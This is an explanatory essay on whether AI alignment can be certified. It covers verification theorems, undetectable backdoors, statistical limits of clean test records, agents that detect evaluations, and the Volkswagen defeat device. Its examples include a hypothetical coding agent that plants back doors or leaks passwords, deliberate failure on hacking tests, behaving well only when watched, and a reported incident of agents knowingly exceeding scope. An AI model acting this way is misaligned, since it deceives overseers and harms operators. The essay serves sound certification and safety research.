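# Certifying AI systems when their alignment cannot be directly verified

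## What a certificate of alignment would have to claim

A certificate is a formal statement by a responsible body that a named system meets a stated standard under stated conditions. People who ride in lifts or fly in aircraft rely on such statements because they cannot check the machinery themselves. Some developers, customers and officials would like advanced AI systems to be certified too, including for alignment, which is a system's disposition to pursue what its developers and users intend, both in testing and in use. No available proof or test settles whether a large AI model has that disposition, so a certifier must rely on weaker evidence. Before considering what that evidence could be, we need to work out what the certificate would claim.

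Suppose a developer sells an AI coding agent, a language model that plans, writes and runs programs over many steps with little supervision. Customers give it access to their servers. The developer wants a certificate that the agent will not covertly work against its operators, the people who run it and whose systems it touches. The agent would breach this claim by planting a back door, switching off a log or quietly weakening a security test, but not by openly refusing a task.

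### The vocabulary, applied to a lift

Most of the terms come from engineering and are easier to explain with a lift than with a language model. *Directive 2014/33/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) requires a lift car that hangs on ropes or chains to have at least two independent ones. The lift must not start normally when the load exceeds its rating, and it must have an overspeed governor, a device that trips if the car runs too fast. Engineers call these specified requirements. The other terms name ways of finding out whether a lift meets them, or of vouching that it does.

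ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the joint vocabulary of two international standards bodies, defines verification as confirming the "truthfulness" of a claim about past events or existing results. For example, an inspector can check a test record to verify an installer's claim that a lift's governor tripped at the right speed last week. Validation confirms only the "plausibility" of a claim about an intended future use, such as the installer's claim that the lift will cope with years of hospital porters pushing beds in and out of it. No record can confirm that claim. An alignment certificate is mostly about conduct that has not happened yet, so it belongs with validation.

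An audit gathers information about a thing and judges how far it meets requirements set beforehand. An auditor at the lift factory might check how closely fitters follow the written procedure for anchoring cables.

Assurance is the evidence and argument that justify confidence in a claim about a system. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) call a system assured when there are good reasons to believe that it will not show certain harmful behaviour, or will show it very rarely, say no more than once in a million demands (occasions on which the system has to work). For critical computer-controlled systems, the figure is typically below one in a billion, which testing alone cannot support. Engineers must also have a near-complete understanding of how the system works. They have this for a speed governor, but Bloomfield and Rushby consider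 it infeasible at present for machine learning.

Certification comes at the end, when a notified body, an organisation that a member state has appointed for such checks, examines the finished lift. If it is satisfied, it issues a final inspection certificate that, under European Union rules, mentions the examinations and tests carried out. Strictly, certification is a "third-party attestation", an ISO/IEC phrase quoted in IAF's *What is certification?* (2021). A maker who vouches for its own lift issues a declaration instead. Neither a certificate nor a declaration is a legal guarantee by itself, according to the ISO/IEC note in Gaia-X's glossary entry *Attestation*.

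### Good behaviour and a good disposition

Alignment is a fact about how a system would act across the situations that might arise, including those in which nobody is looking. In the same way, a wine glass standing on a shelf is fragile because of what would happen if it fell.

Suppose the coding agent has finished 50,000 tasks and reviewers have found nothing wrong in the logs. An agent that does the operators' work and would go on doing it could have produced those logs. So could an agent with a hidden objective, which is a goal that it pursues and does not reveal under ordinary questioning or testing. This second agent would copy the company's passwords to an outside server as soon as it reached a machine that keeps no logs, but it has not reached one yet. Both agents have behaved well in 50,000 tasks, but only the first is disposed to behave well.

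*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) assumes, but does not prove, that for any finite set of inputs there are two systems that give the same output on every input in the set yet differ in alignment. This assumption is hard to give up. Agarwal argues that if some finite set of inputs did determine a system's alignment, alignment would amount to passing a test, and a system could do anything outside the test and still count as aligned.

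An aligned agent can also cause harm, for example by wiping a customer's database because the documentation was wrong, and a misaligned one may never do any damage while in service. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, concludes that harmful outcomes cannot by themselves show that a system was misaligned, and that alignment should be judged against a target people fix in advance, much as negligence law judges an act by what was knowable at the time. Großmann also cites the 2026 case in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, called it a misalignment incident, using a definition that does not depend on harm. The agents had noted that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued anyway.

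### Three claims of safety

Someone who calls the coding agent safe may be making any of three claims. A claim of inability says that the agent cannot do serious harm because it is not good enough at hacking or at hiding its tracks. A claim of control is that safeguards would stop it, because it works in a sandbox (an isolated environment), a person approves each change, and it never holds the passwords to live systems. A claim of alignment, the only one of the three that concerns the agent's disposition, is that it would not do serious harm even if it were able to and no safeguards stopped it.

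Evidence for one claim can be useless for another, or even count against it. If a sandbox blocks forty attempts by the agent to reach an outside server in a month, that is strong evidence that the sandbox works, but the attempts themselves are strong evidence against the agent's alignment. An agent that fails every hacking test may lack the skill, but it may also be failing on purpose, in which case the claim that it can't hack is false because the claim that it is aligned is false.

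The claims also lapse for different reasons. A claim of inability lapses when the developer releases a more capable version, and a claim of control lapses when a customer who is pleased with the agent gives it passwords to live systems. People want the stronger claim of alignment, though it is hard to support, because an aligned agent could be trusted with those passwords.

Bloomfield and Rushby would rely mainly on control. In this approach, which they call the dependability perspective, engineers surround the AI component with simpler guards and rely little or not at all on the component's own good conduct. The opposite approach, which they call the trustworthiness perspective, tries to assure the component itself. For a company that wants its servers safe, the guards look like the better choice. But they do not yield a certificate of alignment, and Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that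 some guards need AI themselves to perceive what is going on. A guard that has to spot a subtle back door in ten thousand lines of code is probably another language model, and the claim of control then depends partly on that model's disposition.

### A disputed standard

A certificate needs a standard, and there is no agreed standard for alignment. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out four requirements for a solution for superintelligent AI, meaning AI vastly better than any human expert at almost every cognitive task. People would have to avoid losing control to AI systems that seek power in unintended ways (Safety), gain access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI (Benefits), build superintelligent agents (Creation), and become able to draw out the agents' main useful capabilities safely (Elicitation).

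None of the four conditions directly concerns what the AI wants, and Carlsmith deliberately leaves open what role its motivations play. In principle, then, people could solve the problem in his sense using well-guarded agents whose goals are in doubt, and the claim that those agents are aligned could still be false.

He also sets aside five more exacting standards. "Safety at all scales" means being able to scale up safely to the most powerful agents possible, and "fully competitive safety" means doing so while keeping pace with reckless rivals. "Permanent safety" rules out any later loss of control, while "near-term safety" rules out a loss within roughly the first few decades. "Complete alignment" requires AIs to fully share the values people would endorse in the limit of reflection. Several of these standards depend largely on the world around the system, such as whether rivals are reckless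 or control lasts for decades, and no examination of the coding agent could reveal that. Complete alignment is a property of a system, but a certifier would first need to know what those values are.

Großmann argues that alignment has no stable target. Intentions and values differ between people, conflict with one another, and shift over time, partly under the influence of AI systems themselves. One reply is to align AI with principles produced by a fair process. Großmann finds that more plausible than a single correct set of values, but argues that it only shifts the difficulty to defining a fair process.

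This objection is much weaker against the coding agent's certificate, because neither the developer nor the customer wants secret back doors, however much they may disagree about other things. Carlsmith similarly argues that behaviour is unintended if the designers would plainly have rejected it after a little thought, even if they never considered the situation. Großmann also accepts that people can specify a target for narrow tasks, but doubts that anyone can guarantee a system will meet it in open-ended use. However, the certificate's claim is so narrow that an agent could deserve it and still flatter its users or openly ignore their instructions.

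### What the certificate must state

Suppose the certificate reads, "The Institute states that Agent 3.1, as installed at this company, will not covertly work against its operators while it runs on the test servers with full logging, until 31 December 2027." That sentence contains a claim, the system it covers, conditions of use, a period and a certifier. European Union rules similarly require the certificate for a lift's safety component to include the maker's name and address, the conclusions of the examination, any conditions of validity, and the details needed to identify the approved type.

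A small change of wording alters the claim more than any other item in the certificate. If "will not" becomes "did not, in 2,000 test tasks", the certificate is a record of past behavior, which an inspector can verify in the ISO/IEC sense but which gives no guarantee about future behavior. If it becomes "will do so at most once in a million tasks", the claim has the form that Bloomfield and Rushby want, but it allows for a betrayal about every hundred days if all copies of the agent together complete 10,000 tasks a day. A rate is also an odd measure of deliberate conduct, since an agent that waits for the right moment to betray has a rate of zero until then.

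Lift law already allows certification of several different objects. EU-OSHA, the European Union's agency for safety at work, lists procedures for the final inspection of a lift, for random checks of components against an approved type, and for conformity based on a maker's full quality assurance. A certificate for the agent's underlying model would leave customers free to connect that model to anything. In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) complain that evaluators mostly assess only the model, although results in use depend on access controls, company procedures and the safeguards around it. A certificate for the deployment would cover those, but would lapse when the company swapped a tool. A certificate for the developer or its process would mean that the firm builds and checks its agents in an approved way, but the firm could still produce a bad agent.

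A certificate for one agent also does not extend to a team. Großmann cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues in which teams of agents met business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. However, nobody had shown that the single agents were aligned to begin with.

Conditions of use can undermine a certificate's claim that an agent is aligned. The condition "with full logging" doesn't affect the claim if the logs merely keep a record, but it defeats the claim if the agent behaves well only because it is logged. If the certificate also requires "that a person approves every command", it certifies control rather than alignment, and a thoroughly misaligned agent could qualify for it.

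An alignment certificate would have to state when it stops being valid. Certificates for management systems, such as a firm's quality procedures, follow a three-year cycle. Some certifiers had been printing a one-year expiry, partly to make sure that clients paid for the next check, and European Accreditation (2026) ruled against the practice. A fixed period suits a factory's procedures better than an AI model, which its developer may update at any time. As Papakonstantinou and colleagues observe, even a flawless test before release captures a single moment, and the inputs and the ways people use the system change afterwards. It would make more sense for an alignment certificate to expire after a specified event, such as further training or a new class of permissions. The certificate should also give the date of the standard it is based on. *Scope of certification*, from the European Union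 Agency for Railways, gives an ISO/IEC definition under which a certificate's scope includes the standard's publication date.

Finally, only an independent body can issue a certificate proper. A document signed by the developer is a declaration, and one signed by a customer is a second party's opinion. ISO/IEC counts an outside consultant who acts for the developer and under its control as the developer, so such a consultant cannot issue a certificate either. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the United States government agency NTIA, also makes independent evaluation a prerequisite for certification. It distinguishes voluntary certification, which helps buyers choose, from mandatory certification before release, which is a form of licensing. Wrongly refusing to certify the coding agent would lose the developer some sales under a voluntary scheme, but would keep a good product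 off the market under a mandatory one.

### Direct verification and its substitutes

Direct verification means establishing a claim by proof, or by a measurement that settles it. Agarwal's example of proof is a sorting algorithm. Programmers accept it because they can show that it puts every admissible list in order, not because it has already sorted many lists. The lift is an example of measurement. An inspector overloads the car, presses the button and sees that it stays put. That comes close to settling the matter, because engineers understand the mechanism and it works the same way when no one is inspecting it. Tests of the coding agent do not provide the same assurance, because advanced models are increasingly able to detect a test and adjust their behaviour to it, as Papakonstantinou and colleagues warn. Researchers call the ability to detect tests evaluation awareness.

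A certifier then has only indirect evidence, which can make alignment more or less likely but can't settle the question. The 50,000 clean tasks are indirect evidence, and so is anything researchers can learn from the model's internal workings.

Agarwal gives each system f a score A(f) between 0 and 1 and counts f as aligned when A(f) ≥ 1 − δ, where δ is a stated tolerance. A certification procedure is sound if it returns "aligned" only for systems that meet this threshold, and complete if it returns "aligned" for every system that does. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since a procedure that rejects every system is sound and one that passes every system is complete. Agarwal argues that no procedure can be both sound and complete over open-ended inputs and also finish in a practical amount of time.

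Certifiers who cannot verify alignment directly have four substitutes. The most obvious is to collect indirect evidence until misalignment looks improbable enough. The second is a safety case, a structured argument that sets out the evidence step by step so that critics can look for flaws. The third is a process-based standard, under which the certifier examines how the developer built and checked the agent but does not measure the agent's disposition. The fourth is legitimacy, meaning either a body's right to accept the remaining risk on other people's behalf or those people's acceptance of that right. Unlike the other three, legitimacy adds no evidence about the agent.

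## What mathematical proof can and cannot certify

Certifiers would not need substitutes if they could prove that the coding agent is aligned. Agarwal argues that they cannot, because no verification procedure can be sound, complete and fast at once. This argument rests on two theorems. The first, about computation, is correct but matters less to a certifier than it seems to. The second, about evidence, holds only for a certifier who never looks inside the system.

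### Why exact checking is slow

Agarwal calls a procedure tractable if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's parameter count, where parameters are the values that training adjusts. According to the theorem about computation, no sound and complete procedure can be tractable. Agarwal argues this separately for simple networks and for systems that can carry out any computation.

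A feedforward ReLU network is a simple neural network that passes numbers through layers of units. Each unit adds up its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero if it is not. To verify such a network, a certifier has to find out whether any permitted input leads to a forbidden output. If the certifier fixes which units are on, meaning their sums are positive, and which are off, the network reduces to linear equations, and a computer can quickly tell whether that pattern allows a forbidden output. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10⁹⁰, and nobody knows a method that is fast for every network. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) shows that the problem is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems, in scheduling and packing for example, for which researchers have found none in decades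 of trying. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

Agarwal takes the NP-completeness result from Katz and colleagues, whose *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver for these problems. Sälzer and Lange found and repaired gaps in the original proof, which had not ruled out bad inputs with impossibly many digits. They also showed that the problem stays hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. The NP-complete question is whether a bad input exists, while a certifier wants to establish that none does. Anyone can confirm that a network is bad by running it on one bad input, but a proof that it is good may have to cover a vast number of patterns.

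For systems that can carry out any computation, Agarwal relies on a theorem Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice showed that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program ever wipes the customer's database. Someone could then add an instruction to any harmless program to wipe the database when the program finishes. The checker's verdict would reveal whether the original program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide that for every program.

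### Machines with finite memory

Rice's theorem does not apply to the coding agent's model. Agarwal accepts that language models with a fixed context window (a limit on how much text they can take in at once) and finite numerical precision are not Turing-complete, meaning that they cannot carry out every possible computation. They fall well short of Turing-completeness. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) shows that, under standard assumptions, transformers (the networks behind most language models) cannot perfectly solve some well-known logic problems once the input is long enough, even if their precision grows slowly with the length of the input, and practical transformers have fixed precision.

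The agent is more powerful than its model alone because it can save notes to disk and run programs, but a disk is finite too. A one-terabyte disk has 2 to the power of 8 trillion possible states. The question is decidable because a certifier could in principle go through them all, but there are far too many to check in practice.

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, studied how hard it is to determine whether any text makes a given encoder (a transformer that reads a text and classifies it) answer "accept". For idealised encoders, no algorithm can always determine this. Limiting the length of the text makes the problem decidable, but it is still NP-complete or harder. Using arithmetic with a fixed number of digits also makes it decidable, but NEXPTIME-hard, which means that any method needs exponential time in the worst cases. Real models use such arithmetic,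 so the question can be answered in principle, but the calculation can be impossibly long.

As Großmann points out, these are worst-case results, and they do not imply that every restricted system or property is hard to verify. Programmers have proved that particular sorting programs work, despite Rice's theorem. Certifiers also have little need for completeness. A lift inspector rejects a car that hangs on one rope, however strong, because the law requires two, so manufacturers fit two. Similarly, a sound and fast procedure that rejected most aligned agents would still be very useful if developers could build a good agent that passed it. Nobody yet knows how to build such an agent, which is a bigger obstacle for certifiers than the loss of completeness.

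### A certifier who may only ask questions

According to the theorem about evidence, a sound and tractable procedure cannot be complete. A fast procedure can check only finitely many inputs, and Agarwal assumes that some misaligned system matches an aligned one on all of them. The procedure must then give both systems the same verdict. If it passes both, it is unsound, and if it rejects both, it is incomplete.

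Agarwal illustrates this with a classifier that takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is above a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. The classifier counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A classifier with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 is not, but they differ only on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06. A certifier who tries the nine inputs 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 gets identical answers from both. More generally, Agarwal shows that for any n queries, the boundary between aligned and misaligned can be placed so that a sound certifier must wrongly reject every aligned system in an interval at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide, which is 0.05 for nine queries.

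But a certifier who knows the standard knows the boundary is 0.05 and can try x = 0.05. The classifier with θ = 0.04 outputs 1 and the one with θ = 0.06 outputs 0. This single query is sound for the whole family of classifiers, and it wrongly rejects only the one whose threshold is exactly 0.05. Agarwal gets the larger bound by choosing the boundary after the certifier has chosen the queries, as if a manufacturer set a lift's rated load after the inspector had picked the weights.

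A more serious problem is that the certifier in the proof can only query the system. Under Agarwal's own definition, the procedure receives the system itself, and a developer can give a certifier the model's weights, its learned parameters. In the example, the certifier could read θ and compare it with 0.05, which is sound, complete and instantaneous. Agarwal claims that the theorem would hold even if fast methods for NP-complete problems existed. That is wrong for a certifier that has the weights of a ReLU network. Sälzer and Lange's result covers infinitely many real-numbered inputs, so a fast method would settle the question for all of them without trying them one by one.

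Agarwal also reports an experiment on a network with two inputs and 32 ReLU units, which was supposed to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a certain square. The verifier used interval bound propagation, which passes a range of inputs through the network layer by layer to calculate a guaranteed lower bound on the output. It certified up to 49% of the square and was inconclusive from 64% upwards. Agarwal takes this as confirmation of the theorem, but the theorem is about the limits of queries, and this method reads the weights. It failed because its bounds are loose. An exact check would be easy, since each unit switches on or off along a straight line, and 32 lines cut a square into at most 529 pieces. The network is linear on each piece, so its lowest output there is at a corner. The network was also only 95% accurate, so it may have broken the requirement somewhere, in which case it was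 correct not to certify the whole square.

### A secret trigger

In a much better example of what queries cannot find, the coding agent behaves perfectly unless its input contains one secret 128-bit string, in which case it copies the company's passwords to an outside server. There are 2¹²⁸ such strings, so a certifier who tries n of them at random has a probability of about n/2¹²⁸ of finding the right one. At a billion tries a second for a century, that is about one in 10²⁰. These odds hold even if the certifier knows the standard and exactly how the trick works, and even if nobody moves the boundary afterwards.

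Reading the weights would help reveal a backdoor if its trigger string were stored there in plain form. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether a dishonest trainer could hide a backdoor better. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm adds a program to the classifier that checks for digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. If an applicant pays the firm, it hides a signature in small details of the application, such as the last digits of the requested amount, and the classifier approves the loan.

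This backdoor works for any classifier, provided that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography makes the same assumption. Without the key, no efficient method can find a single input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, even with access to the weights. However, Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the signature checker. A certifier who found an unexplained signature checker inside a coding agent could refuse the certificate without finding the trigger.

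They also built back doors that no efficient method can detect, even given all the weights and the training data. They did this only for networks with one hidden layer and randomly drawn features. The trainer runs the honest algorithm on honest data and tampers only with the random numbers. One version is undetectable if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, and another is undetectable if it is hard to find a faint pattern in a few coordinates of random data.

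Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended this to deeper networks. Honest and tampered models are so similar statistically that even unlimited computing power barely helps to tell them apart. The back door lets the trainer take any input and find a very different one that the network treats as almost the same. But the network's first layer has to be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and the later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. Bogdanov and colleagues also describe earlier work that covers a class of language models using obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs. They consider it far from practical, and it requires even the honest models to contain scrambled circuits. So nobody has shown or ruled out that a developer could hide a back door in an ordinary coding agent from every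 efficient inspection of its weights.

All this concerns a trainer who plants the trigger directly. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that an attacker who can only poison the training data, so that the trigger enters through the labels on examples, cannot achieve the same secrecy. If training can teach the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn the trigger by rerunning the training. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the models could learn the secret key, and both stayed at chance when the key was hard to learn.

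The reasoning may also apply to a trigger that the agent picked up in ordinary training without anyone planting it. That would help the certifier little, though, because the defender needs examples of inputs that set off the bad behaviour, and there may be none before the agent has misbehaved. Kaneko acknowledges that an attacker can make such examples hard to obtain.

### Systems that change

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) reaches the same trilemma without counting queries. It treats an AGI as a system that can carry out any computation and rewrite itself. Gumbau Mezquita argues that we can't escape Rice's theorem just because all hardware is finite, since a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 implies that no algorithm can decide whether a safety property holds on every possible finite machine. This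 need not trouble our certifier, whose certificate covers one version of the agent at one company. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an exhaustive search can settle the matter for a single fixed finite system, although in the worst case the search is impractically long.

The part about self-modification is new, and it matters because developers often update their agents. Gumbau Mezquita proves that, for certain rules of modification, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next modification will change its safety status. Gumbau Mezquita then concludes that no algorithm can decide this even for programs already known to be safe.

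The paper's own example shows that this conclusion does not follow. In the example, a program is safe if it gives an answer on every input, and the modification makes it give no answer on any input except 0. Every modified program is therefore unsafe, so the only undecidable question is whether the program is safe before the modification. Anyone who knows that it is safe also knows that the modification will make it unsafe.

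The weaker claim that no algorithm can determine, for every certified program, whether it will stay safe after a modification does hold. Suppose that a program is "safe" if it answers 0 to the input 0, and that the modification makes it treat every input as the next number up. The modified program is then safe only if the current one answers 0 to the input 1, which the certificate does not cover and no algorithm can determine for every program. But a developer does not have to accept arbitrary modifications, and the certificate can lapse at each update. Gumbau Mezquita objects that the new version would already be acting without a certificate while it is being checked. The developer can avoid this by keeping the new version switched off until the check is complete.

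Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a second AI cannot solve the problem by supervising the first, since a supervisor able to follow everything an AGI does would be an AGI too and would need its own supervisor. The proof assumes that the supervisors also rewrite themselves, but a company does not have to use a supervisor that does.

### What remains provable

Proof is possible for small components if the certifier has enough time. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on the networks of a prototype of ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and it could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could. Agarwal considers exact solvers practical for embedded controllers and for safety-critical classifiers with a limited range of inputs. A certifier with less time can use bound propagation and certify only a stated region of inputs. The tools for large language models are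 much weaker. Sälzer and colleagues found only a few methods for verifying safety properties of transformers, none of them complete.

Engineers can also design a system so that a proof is easy. Some build networks whose output provably cannot change much when the input changes slightly. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a method that works even on a classifier from a malicious trainer. The user runs the classifier on several randomly altered copies of each input and averages the answers, which guarantees that very similar inputs get similar results. The guarantee covers only changes below a chosen size, and a trainer who knows that size can plant a back door triggered by a larger change.

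For the coding agent, the obvious candidate for proof is the gate between the agent and the live servers. If the gate is 200 lines of ordinary code, an engineer may well be able to prove that it never forwards a command without a person's approval. That proof would support a claim of control, but it would not show what the agent would do if its commands went through without approval.

### Guaranteed safe AI

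Some researchers want proof to play a much larger role. Their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the effects will be acceptable if the world model is right. The AI can do the hard work of finding the proof without having to be trusted, because a program simple enough for people to verify by hand can check the proof.

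Suppose a program has to seat wedding guests at two tables so that no enemies sit together. If it succeeds, it prints the seating plan. If the task is impossible, it prints a ring of an odd number of guests, each an enemy of the next. Such a ring cannot be split between two tables without putting enemies together. Either answer takes a minute to check, however complicated the program is. The British research programme Safeguarded AI aims to obtain checkable proofs about far harder things, such as the behaviour of machines controlled by software.

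A coding agent could submit each code change with a proof that the company's program will never send the password file to an outside address. The trilemma does not rule this out, because the agent can keep rewriting its code until it finds a version it can prove safe.

Critics object that the hard part is formalising the world and the harm. "Never sends the password file to an outside address" is fairly easy to define, but "contains no back door" is much harder, because an account that lets support staff reset passwords may be a convenience or a back door, depending on who knows about it and why it is there. The proof also covers only what is in the world model, which may leave out an email in which the agent persuades an engineer to switch off the checker. Agarwal, too, warns that a proof is only as good as the match between the specification and what people mean by alignment, and thinks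 that ensuring a bounded set of inputs covers real use is harder than the verification itself.

Großmann adds that the relevant facts may not exist yet. An AI that improves a protein interaction for a new drug may violate no specification that people could write today. If a new pathogen later turns out to rely on a closely related interaction, the same work could help someone cause great harm.

Narrow proofs are still worth having for the company's servers, but each one is about a piece of code, not the agent that wrote it. A misaligned agent could prove that its code meets the specification and still put a back door in behavior the specification doesn't cover.

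## What a clean test record shows

Most of what people know about how an AI model behaves comes from testing it. A developer that cannot prove its coding agent is aligned can still run the agent on 10,000 tasks and have reviewers search every run for back doors, disabled logs and copied passwords. If the reviewers find none, the developer can report that to the certifier. The value of that record depends mostly on whether the agent behaves the same way in tests as it does in use.

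### Ten thousand clean runs

In the most favourable case, the developer draws the test tasks at random from the work that customers will give the agent. The runs are independent, the reviewers miss nothing, and the agent treats a test like any other task. The agent then has a fixed probability p of betraying its operators on a task, and the probability of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the probability p of failure on each test were large, a long run of n tests without a failure would be unlikely. Statisticians conventionally rule out any value of p that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The largest remaining value satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound on p is about 3/n.

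After 10,000 clean runs, the bound is 3 betrayals in 10,000 tasks. If all copies of the agent together complete 10,000 tasks a day, the record is compatible with three betrayals a day. To support a claim of "at most once in a million tasks", the developer would need three million clean runs. A single betrayal in 10,000 runs raises the bound to about 4.7 in 10,000. Correcting the fault doesn't restore the old bound, because the corrected agent is a new system without a test record.

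The 95% means that the rule goes wrong for at most one in twenty of the agents that certifiers test. The probability that this particular agent's rate is below the bound can differ from 95%, because it also depends on how common misaligned agents are.

Small departures from the favourable case weaken the bound. Suppose the 10,000 runs consist of 100 tasks that the agent repeated 100 times each. If the agent's conduct depends mainly on the task, the developer has closer to 100 trials, and the bound rises to about 3%. If instead the reviewers catch only 60% of betrayals, the bound is 3/(0.6n), or 5 in 10,000. The developer can estimate the reviewers' success rate by planting back doors for them to find, but the estimate covers only the kinds of back door that the developer has thought of.

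The reviewer is often another language model. *Towards Statistical Verification for Trustworthy AI* warns that learned evaluators can introduce dependencies that break the assumptions behind a statistical certificate, so a system can appear certified while it violates the constraint. For example, a reviewing model that can't detect one type of back door will miss it in every run, so adding more runs won't help.

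### One failure in a billion hours

Bloomfield and Rushby gave a failure rate below one in a billion as the typical figure for critical computer-controlled systems. If that means one failure in a billion hours, showing it by the 3/n rule would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years for a single copy of the agent.

A developer can run many copies of an agent at once more easily than many aircraft, and a million copies would finish three billion hours of testing in 125 days. At a dollar an hour for each copy, though, the test would cost three billion dollars. Each copy would also need its own supply of realistic work, and somebody would have to review all of it. The developer would have to start again after a single failure or a new version of the agent.

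Engineers sometimes try to reach such figures by combining two less reliable parts. Suppose the agent plants a back door in one task in 30,000 and a separate monitor misses one back door in 30,000. Multiplying the two rates gives one undetected back door in 900 million tasks, and the developer could test each part with about 90,000 trials. But the multiplication is valid only if the monitor catches this agent's back doors as reliably as it caught those in its own test. An agent that planted back doors deliberately would presumably choose ones that were hard to spot. Testing the agent and monitor together would directly measure how often both fail, but for a target of one in a billion that again takes three billion trials.

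A clean test record alone gives limited assurance about future runs. Suppose the certifier starts with no idea how likely the agent is to betray on any given run, and treats every probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n clean runs, the probability that the next m runs will also be clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 10,000 clean runs, the agent has about an even chance of completing another 10,000 without a betrayal, and about a 1% chance of completing another million. A certifier who wants more confidence needs another reason to trust the agent, such as an understanding of how it works.

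A company protecting its servers may not need a betrayal rate as low as one in a billion. For many customers, one in a million tasks would be good enough, and a large developer could probably manage the three million clean runs needed to support that figure. The more serious difficulty is that the agent may behave differently in a test than in other tasks.

### Passing by recognising the test

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) considers agents whose actions depend partly on a signal correlated with being tested. For a coding agent, the signal could be a file called "grader", passwords that look invented, or a suspiciously tidy server. The agent does not need to understand that the signal means "test", since any correlation is enough.

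Agarwal assumes that an aligned and a misaligned agent can act identically in every test. If so, no procedure that relies only on test behaviour can tell them apart.

The assumption is nearly the same as the conclusion, but the signal does show how the 3/n rule can stop applying to behaviour in use. In the favourable case, a larger n lowers the bound on the rate of betrayal in use. If the agent conditions on signs of testing, a million more tests of the same kind lower only the bound on its rate of betrayal in tests. Its trigger is the absence of a test, which is much easier to set off than the secret 128-bit string that a dishonest trainer might plant.

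Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated agent that has to reach a goal on a 10 × 10 grid containing deadly lava. In the 1,000 test layouts, blue guardrails always surround the bridge across the lava. In deployment, the guardrails are there only half the time, but the lava is just as deadly. A robust agent avoids the lava with or without guardrails. A second agent's objective also includes taking as few steps as possible. It follows the safe path if the density of guardrails is above 0.9, and otherwise takes a risky shortcut.

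Each agent ran 100,000 times under each set of conditions. In the tests, the robust agent failed 9 times and the shortcut-taker 8 times. In use, the robust agent failed 24 times and the shortcut-taker 48,381 times. A certifier who saw 8 failures in 100,000 tests would calculate a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 14 in 100,000. The shortcut-taker's failure rate in use was more than 3,000 times that bound.

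Removing the guardrails from a few test layouts would have exposed the shortcut-taker, but the certifier would have needed to know that guardrails were the cue. A coding task has thousands of features that could be the cue. An agent that responds to the cue may also have no hidden objective. Santos-Grueiro describes a third agent that relies on the guardrails to find its way and falls into the lava when they are missing.

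Santos-Grueiro also built a language model that switches in this way. He trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, to print one label when told in its instructions that it was being evaluated, and another when told it was deployed. On new prompts it printed the right label every time. But in 1,440 trials where he reworded the statement that it was deployed, the model printed the deployment label only once. It printed the evaluation label 501 times and neither label in the rest. A certifier who tried to imitate real use in slightly different words would almost certainly have missed the deployment behaviour, so a switch that depends on exact wording can be harder to catch than one that survives rewording. But Santos-Grueiro trained the switch deliberately, so his model isn't evidence that ordinary training produces such switches.

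### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions certification with software that recognised the official test. The test was easy to recognise because it took place on rollers in a laboratory, followed a fixed schedule of speeds, and hardly involved the steering wheel. When the software detected these conditions, it ran the emissions controls in full. Regulators relied on these accurate test results to certify the cars for years. On the road, the software cut the controls back, and the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed. American law calls such a mechanism a defeat device.

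Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy, though they were not looking for fraud. They fitted diesel cars with portable instruments and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen that had met the legal limit for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory emitted up to about 35 times that limit on the road. California's regulators then ran their own tests, and for more than a year Volkswagen blamed technical problems. It admitted installing the device in September 2015, after regulators made clear that they would not approve its next diesel models without a proper explanation. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

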